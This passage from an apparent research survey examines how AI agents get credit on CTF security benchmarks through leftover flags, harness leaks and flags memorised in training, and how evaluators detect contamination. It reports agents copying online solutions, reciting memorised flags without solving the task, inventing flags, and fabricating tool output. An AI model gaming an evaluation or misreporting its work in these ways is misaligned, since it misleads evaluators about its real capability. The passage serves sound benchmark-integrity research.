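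Old tasks often need repairs before they can be used, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. Lee and colleagues identified 26 problem tasks in NYU CTF Bench. Nine lacked the files needed to build their containers, seven relied on internal networks or dead web addresses, and five lacked essential files. The researchers rebuilt 11 of these 21. Anyone who rebuilds a container has to decide again where the flag goes and which files the agent will receive, perhaps years after the original author made those choices.

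The remaining five tasks had oddities such as fake flags, hidden files or error output. Lee and colleagues left these tasks unchanged because the oddities appeared to be deliberate. Deleting everything that looks like a stray flag would therefore break some legitimate puzzles.

Agents also search more thoroughly than people do. An agent can list every file it has access to and, within seconds, search them all for text in the flag's format, which the prompt usually provides. A player with a few hours left will probably open only the files that look relevant, so an agent can easily find a leftover flag that most players would never come across.

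If a human player in a live contest finds the flag in a file that shouldn't contain it, they can report the mistake, and the organisers may repair the task while others are still working on it. When an agent finds the flag there, the harness records a success, and the mistake can stay in the benchmark until somebody reads the trace.

### Why exposure helps some models and not others

An exposed flag affects a score only if the agent can reach it, notices it and submits it. Whether the agent can reach it depends partly on the evaluator. If one laboratory allows full internet access and another blocks the network, the same model could copy the flag in the first setting but have to find the exploit in the second.

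CAISI's agents could reach the internet through their shell and Python tools while working on Cybench. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task using an online solution, one in which o3 did, and none for nine other models, including Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1. CAISI notes that GPT-5 and o3 were more recent and more capable, but four instances are too few to establish a pattern, particularly because the number of runs per model varied and CAISI's search could have missed some cases.

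AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat on cyber tasks. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave as intended, substantially influence how often models try. This is compatible with CAISI's finding because CAISI counted successes, while AISI counted attempts. A more capable model could try as often as a weaker one but succeed more often, for example because it is better at finding the right page and picking out the flag.

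A leftover flag can also help a weaker model more than a stronger one. A strong model might solve the bakery task in three commands and never open the folder that contains the flag, while a weaker model that gets stuck may keep looking through files until it finds the flag.

A leftover file can change how models rank as well as their scores. On the 40-task version of Cybench, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. If only one of two equally skilled models reads two leftover flags, it could finish up to 5 points ahead.

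A leak in the harness has a different effect, because every model receives the flag. Suppose one model can solve 30 of 40 tasks without leaked flags and another can solve 10, and the harness reveals the flags for 10 tasks chosen at random. If both models submit every flag they receive, the stronger one gains 2.5 tasks on average, because it would have solved 7.5 of those 10 anyway. The weaker one would have solved 2.5, so it gains 7.5. Their expected totals are then 32.5 and 17.5, and the gap shrinks from 20 tasks to 15.

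## Flags memorised in training

Cleaning up a task's files does not help if the model has already memorised the flag in its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. Much of language models' training text comes from the public web, where players and organisers have posted solutions to contest tasks for years.

### How a flag enters the weights

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next in existing text becomes more probable. Suppose the text includes a write-up of the bakery task that ends "the staff page gives us `demo{stale_but_valid}`". Nothing earlier in the write-up would let a reader predict the word "stale", so the prediction can improve only if the weights store a link between this bakery and this string. After enough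 adjustments, the model may write the flag when a prompt describes the same bakery.

Memorisation happens in ordinary, well-run training. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small text-prediction model on it. The model was too small to store the news word for word, and they stopped training before its predictions on unseen text began to get worse. It still completed the number when given the first two to four digits.

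Write-ups are the most obvious source of memorised flags. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 8,361 write-ups from CTFtime, but found at least one for only 150 of the 658 contest tasks they checked.

Repositories of solutions are another source. Players post the scripts that solved a task, and organisers often publish the whole task after the contest. How much a repository reveals depends on how it stores the flag. The pwn.college archive, from which Zhuo and colleagues took their tasks, keeps many flags only as SHA-256 hashes. A program can check a submission against a hash, but a model trained on the hash would not learn the flag from it.

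Benchmarks also put copies of flags online. Zhang and colleagues made all of Cybench's code and data public, which lets other researchers repeat the experiments but also lets companies collecting training data find the material. A benchmark's record of a task can be worse than a write-up because it may hold the task's description and its flag a few lines apart. Evaluators send models the same description, so the prompt can repeat the words that preceded the flag in training.

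A published agent trace contains the prompt, the commands that worked and the flag in one document. Researchers have good reason to release traces, since outsiders can't check a claimed solve without them. Peng and colleagues, for example, released the logs from their comparison of attack frameworks, which produced more than 1,500 of them. Many of the frameworks output made-up flags, so a model trained on logs like these can also memorise strings that were never correct.

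### Measuring how well a model has memorised a string

Carlini and colleagues needed a way to detect memorisation even when a model doesn't recite the secret. They inserted random strings, which they called canaries, into the training data. They then asked how highly the trained model ranked each inserted string among all the strings they could have inserted instead. The measure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the true string)

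where rank 1 is the candidate that the model considers most likely. The name is unfortunate here, because this exposure is a property of a model's weights, while direct exposure is a flaw in a task. A flag in a perfectly packaged task can have the highest possible exposure score, and a flag that a builder forgot in a readable file can have a score near zero.

The invented flag `demo{7c1f09ae52d4}` has 12 random hexadecimal characters between the braces. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16¹² = 2⁴⁸ candidates, or about 281 trillion. The first term of the formula is therefore 48.

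| Rank of the true flag | Exposure score | Guesses needed, working down the model's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 − 0 = 48 | 1 |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 48 − 20 = 28 | About 1 million |
| 2⁴⁷ (halfway down) | 48 − 47 = 1 | About 141 trillion |
| 2⁴⁸ (last) | 48 − 48 = 0 | About 281 trillion |

Someone guessing at random would also need about 141 trillion attempts on average, so a score around 1 means the model is no help. Each additional point halves the number of attempts needed. A score of 28 is strong evidence that the string was in the training data, although an agent allowed three submissions still could not use it.

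Nobody can score all 281 trillion strings, so researchers estimate the rank from a sample or fit a curve to the sampled probabilities. If the true flag ranks first in a sample of a million candidates, its score within that sample is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, but the sample alone can't show whether the full score is 25 or 48. In experiments at OpenAI using reference codes with 2⁴³ possible values, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026, *Unmasking the Secret Code*) compared each true code with 19,999 others, so the highest score they could record was 14.29.

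A model may also fail to write a flag that has a high exposure score. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the inserted nine-digit number ranked first out of a billion. It began with a 2, but the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so a program that always took the most probable next digit would have missed it. A model might likewise give the bakery's hexadecimal flag a probability of one in a million, far higher than one in 281 trillion, and still almost never submit it. The exposure score can therefore detect memorisation too weak to have changed a benchmark result.

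#### Why readable flags are weaker

Many contest flags are short phrases, such as `demo{stale_but_valid}`. Three words from a vocabulary of 2,000 allow 8 billion combinations, or about 33 bits, compared with 48 for the hexadecimal flag. Most of those combinations are nonsense that someone writing a bakery task probably won't choose. If the first and last words each come from a list of 50 that suit the theme, and the middle one from 10 common linking words, there are only 25,000 combinations, or fewer than 15 bits.

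Readable flags are also easier to reconstruct from a partial memory. A model that remembers the first eight characters of the hexadecimal flag still has 65,536 possible endings, whereas one that remembers `stale_but_` needs only one more word. General knowledge of English makes "valid" and a few alternatives much likelier than other words, so three submissions might be enough.

The same knowledge of English makes exposure scores harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues point out that a good model should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Suppose a model that has never seen the bakery flag ranks it 1,000th out of the 8 billion combinations because it reads like something a person would write. The flag's exposure score is then about 33 − 10 = 23 without any memorisation.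 An evaluator would have to compare the flag with equally natural phrases, or compare its score with the score from a model that could not have seen it. Flags made of random characters avoid the problem because no random string reads more naturally than another.

### What makes a flag memorable

*FictionalQA* (2025) calls the link between repetition in training and extractable memorisation the most widely corroborated result in this research, and adds that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite emails, some of which contained invented four-digit codes. Codes that appeared 8 times had a median exposure score of 4. At 16 appearances, the scores reached the maximum of 13.29, and the model could often write the code out.

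These counts don't transfer from one model to another. Carlini and colleagues inserted a string 10,000 times into the training data of Smart Compose, Google's email-completion system, and its exposure score reached only 10, because the string was still rare among a billion sequences. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a string inserted only four times. Nobody can say how many write-ups it would take for a current commercial model to memorise a flag. The number would depend on the amount of other text and on details of training that developers rarely publish.

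Memorisation also increases with model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights, according to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found less verbatim memorisation in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 3 billion trained under the same conditions. If this holds for flags, a large model's advantage over a small one on an old benchmark comes from better memory as well as greater skill.

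The text around a flag can make it easier or harder for a model to recall. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or unique sequences and longer prompts among the conditions that increase measured memorisation. A CTF task often has both, since its flag is unique and its description may be several distinctive sentences long. The flag's position may also matter, because *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* found that models recalled the beginning of a repeated book excerpt much better than later parts. A write-up usually gives the flag at the end, perhaps after pages of commands, while a benchmark record can have it near the top. If flags follow the same pattern as book excerpts, models would recall them more easily from benchmark records, but flags may behave differently because the excerpts are long continuous passages.

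The effect of timing depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. At a constant rate, models memorise later material more strongly. In the email experiment, moving eight appearances of a code from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised its median score from 3.26 to 6.80. But developers often reduce the learning rate during training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with a larger model on a banking task, codes in the first fifth scored 8.76 and those in the last fifth scored 1.32. A model may therefore still remember a flag from an old contest.

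How well a model memorises a secret also depends on the other secrets in the data. On the banking task, when every inserted code appeared four times, the codes had a median score of 3.36. When the data also included codes that appeared more often, the scores of the codes that appeared four times rose to the maximum. A model trained on thousands of write-ups might therefore need fewer copies of each new flag to memorise it, but nobody has tested this on flags.

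Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on reverse-engineering tasks. Models reproduced some picoCTF flags from the task descriptions alone, but showed minimal recall of flags from NYU CTF Bench. A likely reason is that picoCTF, as a practice site, attracts more write-ups, which would repeat its flags more often in training data, though differences in the flags themselves could also contribute.

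Repetition does not always lead to memorisation. The developers of the open model Apertus put passages from old books into its training data up to 128 times. They used Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation so that the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation at any frequency, even when the test supplied the preceding 5,000 tokens. This result covers long passages repeated word for word, not short flags that appear across differently worded write-ups.

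A model that fails to recite a string may still have memorised it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measured how much of 81 books a model could reproduce before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning increased the share of each book that the researchers could extract by between 2.5 and more than 15 times. In some of the experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami and the test books were by other authors, so the text of the test books must already have been in the weights. A flag that a model can't produce today could therefore surface in a later version trained further on security tasks.

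### Fine-tuning on runs that ended in the right flag

Developers also train models directly on trajectories, which are records of agents solving tasks. They usually let an existing model attempt many tasks, keep the successful runs and fine-tune a new model on them. For CTF tasks, checking for the flag is a convenient way to identify successful runs.

CTF-Dojo is the clearest public example. Zhuo and colleagues turned the 658 archived tasks into working containers and had two models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, attempt them, which produced 1,006 successful trajectories. They kept at most two per task, leaving 486 trajectories from 274 tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on these. The largest model improved from 60.0% to 83.5% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 10.4% on NYU CTF Bench and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench.

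Milner and colleagues object that a trajectory only had to produce the correct flag, so nobody checked how the agent had obtained it. The archived contests go back to 2011, and many of their flags never change. If DeepSeek had memorised a flag from a write-up, it could have submitted it without solving the task, and the run would have entered the training set as a success.

Zhuo and colleagues removed three tasks that overlapped with the evaluation benchmarks. For tasks that create their flag when the container starts, they generated a new flag for each attempt, so a remembered one would have failed. They also gave the agents write-ups as hints, but removed the flags first and later deleted the hints from the trajectories. These steps make it unlikely that CTF-Dojo taught its models many benchmark flags. The agents could still have recalled flags on training tasks where the flag was fixed.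 And if fine-tuning on one set of books can make a model reproduce others, fine-tuning on CTF-Dojo trajectories might also make Qwen3 reproduce benchmark flags it had learned earlier.

How much a model learns from a bad trajectory depends on where the flag first appears. Fine-tuning normally trains the model to predict only the agent's words, with the prompts and tool outputs as context. In a Stanford student project on reinforcement learning for tasks like those in Cybench, Li used a mask to distinguish tokens the model had written from those that came from the prompt or the environment.

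Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models to write out a code that the input either showed or hid, then tested them with the code hidden. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reached the maximum median score of 13.29 by 16 appearances of the code if the input had hidden it in training, but the median was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances if the input had shown it. Models trained with the code visible had learned to copy from the input. When the researchers put a different code there, GPT-OSS-20B copied that one every time. Results for codes shown in encoded form generally fell in between.

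For the bakery task and the earlier ROT13 puzzle, the result suggests that models learn the flag most effectively from the trajectories with the least evidence of skill.

| Successful trajectory | Where the flag is before the agent writes it | Likely lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent edits the cookie, opens the staff page and submits the flag | Visible in the tool output | Copy the flag from the page |
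| The agent decodes the ROT13 text in its reasoning | Present in encoded form | Decode the text, with some memorisation |
| The agent recalls the flag and submits it | Nowhere | The flag itself |

This extrapolates from short codes in emails, banking queries and screenshots to long agent runs. It also applies only when the model is trained to predict the agent's words alone. If a developer collects a published trace as ordinary web text, the model may also be trained to predict the tool outputs, where the flag on the staff page is as unpredictable as it was in the write-up. The model could then memorise the flag even from an honest trace.

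Deleting the hints in CTF-Dojo may have had a similar side effect. An agent with a write-up in its prompt could go straight to the right file, and after the deletion the trajectory no longer showed why. A model trained on that trajectory has to predict a step that nothing in its context explains, and Schwarzschild and colleagues saw memorisation under those conditions. Zhuo and colleagues checked a fifth of the trajectories for reasoning that repeated or paraphrased the hint, but a command can be based on a write-up without repeating any of its words.

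*Cyber-Zero* (2025), an earlier project, went further and turned write-ups into synthetic trajectories without working tasks, using imagined responses instead of a running target. Its instructions told the model playing the contestant to pretend that it was unfamiliar with the task, explore the files first and consider submitting wrong flags along the way. The comparison in the CTF-Dojo paper lists 9,464 such trajectories. They may well teach useful habits, since the resulting models scored slightly higher on average than those from CTF-Dojo. But they also train a model to act out discovering an answer that the trajectory's writer already knew, so a few exploratory commands at the start of a run are weak evidence that the agent didn't know the answer.

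Reinforcement learning, which Zhuo and colleagues propose as a next step, could make the problem worse. It rewards a model for successful runs, which makes similar behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on the flag, recalling a fixed flag gets the same reward as an exploit, usually in far fewer steps.

### Remembering the flag, the solution or the technique

A write-up can leave a model with three kinds of knowledge, which have different effects on its score.

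| What the model remembers | In the bakery task | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flag | `demo{stale_but_valid}` | Earns credit with no attack, but is useless if the flag changes |
| The solution path | On this site, set `role=staff` and open `/staff` | Removes the need to find the weakness, even if the flag changes |
| The technique | Websites sometimes trust cookies that visitors can edit | Helps on this task and on new ones |

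Remembering a flag raises the score only on tasks that the model would otherwise fail. When a benchmark reports the best of several attempts, even a flag that the model recalls unreliably can often earn credit. Suppose a model cannot solve a task but recalls its flag in one run out of five. Its pass@1 on the task is 20%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

CTF-Dojo gives a rough idea of how much a remembered solution path could help. Zhuo and colleagues ran six models on the 658 tasks with and without write-ups in the prompt, after removing the flags from the write-ups. The write-ups raised the average number of solved tasks from 168 to 217. Only 150 tasks had a write-up, so the gain of 49 equals about a third of them. A memory is usually vaguer than a document in the prompt, so recall probably has a smaller effect. But the experiment shows that knowing the method can turn many failures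 into successes even when the agent has to capture the flag itself.

A solution seen in training may influence a model's choices even if the model remembers it poorly. *Hubble* (2025) reports a test in which researchers inserted one of two paraphrases of a passage into the training data and later checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. Models began to favour the inserted version after as few as four copies. Similarly, an agent choosing between several plausible attacks on a challenge might lean towards the one it had read about in training, even if it couldn't quote the write-up. A reviewer would see a good first choice but no sign that memory had influenced it.

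Remembering a task's solution inflates a model's score, while knowing the technique does not. A single run on an old task rarely shows which of the two the model relied on, since both lead to the same commands. On tasks the model can't have seen, only the technique still helps, so tests for contamination across a benchmark compare results on old and unseen tasks.

### What recall looks like in a run

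Milner and colleagues describe a case from InterCode-CTF in which the agent had no legitimate way to succeed. In the task, `msc_7`, the player must download a program and run it with its help option to reveal the flag. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked this out from the description. It tried several times to download the program, but the host could not be found. It then searched its own machine and found only empty files. It described the task as "well-known" and stated the correct flag without ever having run the program.

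This case is unusually clear because the download was broken. The program was missing, so the flag could not have come from it, and the failed attempts show that the agent looked for the flag before relying on memory. On a working copy, the same model would probably have run one easy command and received credit, and nobody would have learned that it could give the flag without that step. The remark about the task being well known supports this reading but is weak evidence alone, because models also make such remarks before giving wrong answers. Only a small minority of the flags that Milner and colleagues traced were recalled from memory.

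A guessed flag can look like a recalled one, since both appear first in the model's own output. But the guesses that CAISI found on Cybench never succeeded, even though some models guessed in most of their attempts. If a correct flag contains details that the prompt does not suggest, such as an odd spelling or a run of random characters, recall is the better explanation. With a readable flag, it can be unclear whether the model recalled or guessed it, because the model may remember half of the phrase and guess the rest.

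Unlike a model that is guessing, a model that invents a flag treats it as a real find. Peng and colleagues still saw made-up flags when they switched the underlying model in their tests to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Inventing a flag can lower an agent's score, because the agent may treat a task as finished when it could still have solved it.

Sometimes a model invents the evidence as well. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) credits the developers of EnIGMA, a CTF agent that can keep tools such as debuggers open between steps, with identifying "soliloquizing", in which the agent writes tool output without having called the tool. In the bakery task, a soliloquizing model would write the `curl` command with the edited cookie and then make up the staff page, including the flag, before the harness had run anything. The survey notes that solve rates don't show when this happens.

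If the flag on the imagined page is wrong, the run fails. If it is correct, and the model has neither seen it earlier in the run nor derived it, the model most likely memorised it in training. The run would then look better than `msc_7` because it would appear to include a working exploit and the target's response. A harness that accepts the flag anywhere in the conversation would immediately give the run credit. A reviewer could make the same mistake unless the trace records whether each line came from the tool or the model.

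## Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data

Few developers publish their training data, so an evaluator who suspects that a model has seen a benchmark usually has to test the model itself. Some tests try to get it to reproduce memorised text. Others compare its scores on tasks it could have seen with its scores on tasks it could not have seen, or on altered copies of the same tasks. These comparisons work on any model that can attempt the tasks, but the scores can differ for reasons other than memory, most often because one set of tasks is harder.

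### Asking for the flag

In a closed-book probe, the evaluator gives the model only a task's description, with no tools, files or target, and asks for the flag. A model cannot work out the bakery task's flag, `demo{stale_but_valid}`, from a description of the website, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model memorised it. The probe doesn't suit tasks whose description contains the whole puzzle, such as the ROT13 text, because the model can solve those without having memorised the flag.

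Benkraouda and colleagues ran the probe on reverse-engineering tasks, which are almost impossible to solve without the program. They counted exact matches and partial matches, in which the model's answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag.

| Model | Exact picoCTF flags | Partial picoCTF matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.4% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 25.9% |
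| Codex | 0% | 18.5% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 27 tasks, which would mean Opus 4.7 reproduced two complete flags. No model reproduced an exact flag on tasks from NYU CTF Bench, and partial matches never exceeded 3.3%.

The exact matches are hard to explain without memorisation, but the partial matches are weaker evidence of it. If a model guessed `demo{fresh_but_tasty}` for the bakery task, the shared characters `_but_` would count as a partial match. An evaluator could estimate how often such matches occur by chance by comparing each answer with the flags of unrelated tasks.

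A model may have memorised a flag even if a probe fails to elicit it. If the model recalls the flag in one attempt out of five, a single probe misses it 80% of the time, and ten probes all miss it about 11% of the time. The model may also refuse to answer, or it may need the exact wording of the benchmark's prompt to recall the flag. The probe doesn't detect whether the model remembers how to solve the task. An evaluator could ask the model for the solution method, but a good answer might come from general expertise.

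Benchmark builders can use the same idea to remove questions before publication. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark outside security that tests whether agents can combine facts from long documents, had three models attempt each of its 1,604 questions without the documents, with the option to abstain. The builders removed the 190 questions that at least two models answered correctly. Requiring two correct answers makes sense for questions that a model can answer by luck, but one should be enough to remove a question whose answer is a long random flag.

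### Canary strings and text overlap

A canary string is a long random marker, such as `bakery-canary-93b0f4d7c6e1`, that a benchmark's builder places in the benchmark's files. Developers can keep the benchmark out of their training data by discarding every document that contains the marker. If they don't, the model may memorise the marker, and an evaluator can check by supplying the first half and asking for the rest. A model is very unlikely to complete a random marker by chance. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can also calculate the marker's exposure score, as Carlini and colleagues did for the canaries they planted, and compare it with the scores of similar unpublished markers.

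A model that completes the canary marker has trained on text containing it. That text could be a benchmark file without any flags, or a web page that discusses the marker. A model that can't complete it may still have memorised the flags, because players' write-ups don't contain a marker that the benchmark's builder added years later. For the same reason, discarding marked documents leaves those write-ups in the training data. Canaries therefore track copies of a benchmark's own files better than they track the original contest material.

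When a developer does publish the training data, an evaluator can search it directly. Flags make good search terms because they rarely appear in unrelated text. If a search finds the bakery flag beside the task's description, the model had the chance to memorise the link between them but may not have done so. A search that finds nothing is less informative, because a write-up may show the flag only in encoded form or split across lines.

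Training data can contain a benchmark's source material without containing its questions. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) searched the public training data of OLMo, an open family of models, for 13-word sequences from benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another. In the first two rounds of one benchmark, ANLI, they found the opening passages of 72% and 71% of the items, but only 1–4% of the long statements written to go with them. Many of the passages came from Wikipedia, so the training data contained the source material but probably very few of the questions. For a CTF task, the equivalent would be finding the source code of a well-known web server in the training data but not the flag that a contest author hid on the server.

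Evaluators who can't search the training data sometimes search the web instead. For *AICrypto*, a benchmark of cryptography tasks, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked up each of the 135 multiple-choice questions and measured how much wording it shared with the top ten results. The median overlap was zero, and 12 questions had an overlap above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team had already rewritten every question, so low overlap is expected and does not show that the models had never seen the originals.

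### Detectors based on the model's confidence

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so several detectors look for unusually high probabilities. Min-K%, for example, scores a passage by its least likely tokens, on the theory that text from the training data contains few very unlikely ones. But a passage can also score high because the model trained on related material. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied a newer version of Min-K% to an OLMo model, the two ANLI rounds with Wikipedia passages scored highest, although the training data contained few of the actual questions.

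Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how confidence changes when the model sees an example first. Their method, CoDeC, works as follows:

1. Record the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of one item from the benchmark.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and measure the first item again.
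3. Repeat for every item. The contamination score is the share of items on which the model's confidence fell.

If the benchmark is unfamiliar, the extra item gives the model an example of its style and format, which usually raises the model's confidence. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the extra item adds little and may interfere with recall. For example, if adding another task's record lowers the model's confidence on 34 of a benchmark's 40 tasks, the score is 85%.

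Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC, a detector of training data, on 13 models whose training data is public, using both datasets the models had seen and datasets they had not. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 75.7%, 78.5% and 89.6% for three older detectors. This AUC compares whole datasets, so it does not measure how accurately CoDeC identifies individual memorised items.

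CoDeC is hard to use on CTF benchmarks. It needs the probability of every token in a text, and the companies that host commercial models often don't supply these. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, two hosted models returned probabilities only for the top answer tokens, and two others returned none. The scores become stable at about 100 items, but Cybench has 40. Familiarity with similar material also raises the score. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, it scored as highly contaminated even on MMLU questions that they had held back. They therefore say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of CTF write-ups might look contaminated on a new contest written in the usual style.

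Another test hides a word and asks the model to fill it in. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43–70% of hidden words in sentence-pair tasks, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%. The same precaution would matter for a test that hides part of a flag, because flags often contain words from the task's title.

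### Tasks from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a solution that first appeared after its training data ended. If it scores lower on tasks from after that date, memory may have inflated its score on the earlier ones. The comparison requires only the tasks' dates and the model's stated cutoff.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, split by the date each became public. The tasks have no flags. The agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the program's code, and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

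| Model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cutoff had no effect. None of the p-values is small enough to be convincing evidence of a drop. But the later groups are small, and the models solved few tasks in each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11 successes in 88 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%, so the test could have missed a drop of two-fifths from its earlier 11.9%. GPT-4.1's rate fell by about two-fifths, which may be chance.

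A smaller result also counts against a large effect of memory. In a harder version of the test, GPT-4.1 received the code without the description. It reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities overall and 3.5% (5 of 142) of those that became public after its cutoff.

Even a clear result on *CyberGym* would leave the question open for CTF benchmarks, because a model that remembers a flag can submit it without further work. On *CyberGym*, a model that remembers reading about a vulnerability still has to build a working input, and Wang, Shi and colleagues argue that the reasoning needed for this is not publicly available for training. The result is therefore mostly relevant to remembered descriptions and methods.

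Tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff may also differ in other ways. Contest authors may set harder tasks over time, and players may post more write-ups of old contests than of recent ones. *CyberGym* took most of its tasks from an existing collection that ended in July 2024 and added 139 more recent ones that its researchers gathered themselves. GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, so almost all the tasks after its cutoff must be those additions. If the additions were slightly easier or harder than the rest, that would also affect the comparison. Cutoffs are also approximate, because a developer may add newer material in later rounds of training.

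### Tasks with and without public solutions

*AICrypto*'s CTF section compares 85 cryptography challenges that have an official solution online with 65 that have none. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on all 150 challenges and gave each model three attempts per challenge.

If the published solutions had helped, one would expect higher scores on the 85. Every model did worse on them:

| Model | Official solution online (85) | No official solution online (65) |
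| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 solved (47.1%) | 44 solved (67.7%) |
| o3, high reasoning | 40 (47.1%) | 41 (63.1%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 (20.0%) | 19 (29.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 (10.6%) | 9 (13.8%) |

The paper misprints DeepSeek-V3's second rate as 10.59%, but 9 of 65 is 13.8%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the results, but the comparison can't distinguish some inflation from none because the two groups of challenges weren't matched for difficulty. A public solution can hardly make a challenge harder, so the lower score on challenges with public solutions suggests that they were harder to begin with, perhaps because organisers of demanding contests are more likely to publish solutions. If Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 25 percentage points lower on the 85 challenges with public solutions without memorisation, and memorisation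 added 5 points, it would still score 20 points lower on them, close to what the experiment found.

The grouping is also based only on official solutions, and players may have posted their own write-ups for many of the 65. Some models may not have learned from every official solution, because 102 of the challenges date from 2024 or 2025 and those models' training data may have ended before the contests took place.

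The prompts may also have made flags harder to recall, because *AICrypto* replaces each challenge's original description, a likely cue, with a standard prompt. Even if memorisation did not inflate these scores, it could still inflate scores on benchmarks that keep the original descriptions.

### Altered versions of known tasks

An evaluator can alter the benchmark's existing tasks instead of finding a second set. A model that relies on recognising a program should do worse when the program looks different, even if the weakness is the same.

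*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a task's Python code without changing what the program does. It can rename variables and functions, or insert loops, conditions, functions or comments that have no effect. It can also run the code through PyObfuscator, a separate program that encrypts text and compresses the code. Running each task's reference solution confirms that the altered version is still solvable.

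The researchers used 16 tasks, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF, with 24 versions of each, counting the original. They tested 13 model configurations five times on every version, which gives 1,040 attempts for each kind of change.

| Version of the tasks | Attempts solved |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| Comments added | 97.0% |
| Loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
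| The same additions, with names replaced | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated with PyObfuscator | 28.4% |

Replacing the names made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on recognising them. The drop to 64.0% is harder to interpret. The combined changes also make a program more work to read, which explains the drop at least as well as lost memory does. Agents used nearly twice as many tool commands on these versions as on the originals, and searched much more often for particular words in the code. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from agents reaching their limit of 200,000 tokens, and 1.1% from agents submitting three wrong flags.

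Neither result rules out a memorised flag. The changes preserve the program's behaviour, so the original flag presumably stays correct, and a model could submit it from memory without reading the code. But if models had often done this, they would have scored well on the obfuscated versions too. Three of the 16 tasks require little more than running the supplied program, and models solved those in almost every form. Assuming a 100% success rate on those three, the average on the other 13 was only about 12% after obfuscation. Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could sometimes recite flags from picoCTF, the source of most of these tasks, yet agents usually used their whole budget without submitting a correct flag. Recalling complete flags probably contributed little to these scores, unless obfuscation also removed cues that the models needed to remember them.

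Honarvar and colleagues kept only tasks that strong models could already solve reliably, so their findings may not extend to harder tasks, where a remembered flag can raise a score.

### Old tasks against live contests

A model can't have memorised the solution to a new task in a contest that is still running, but entering several agents in the same contest raises a practical problem. If each agent has its own account, the scoreboard fills up with extra teams. If they share an account, the contest site marks a task as solved for all of them as soon as one succeeds.

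Lee and colleagues solved this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the contest site. The agents download tasks through a common interface and send their flags to the proxy. For each task, the proxy forwards submissions to the contest's server until the server confirms a correct flag, then records that flag and checks later submissions against it locally. It keeps a separate list of solved tasks for each agent, which hides each agent's solves from the others. On the contest site, the agents appear as one team that solves each task at most once. The system works with CTFd, the software that ran at least 45 of the 192 online contests listed on CTFtime between January and August 2025.

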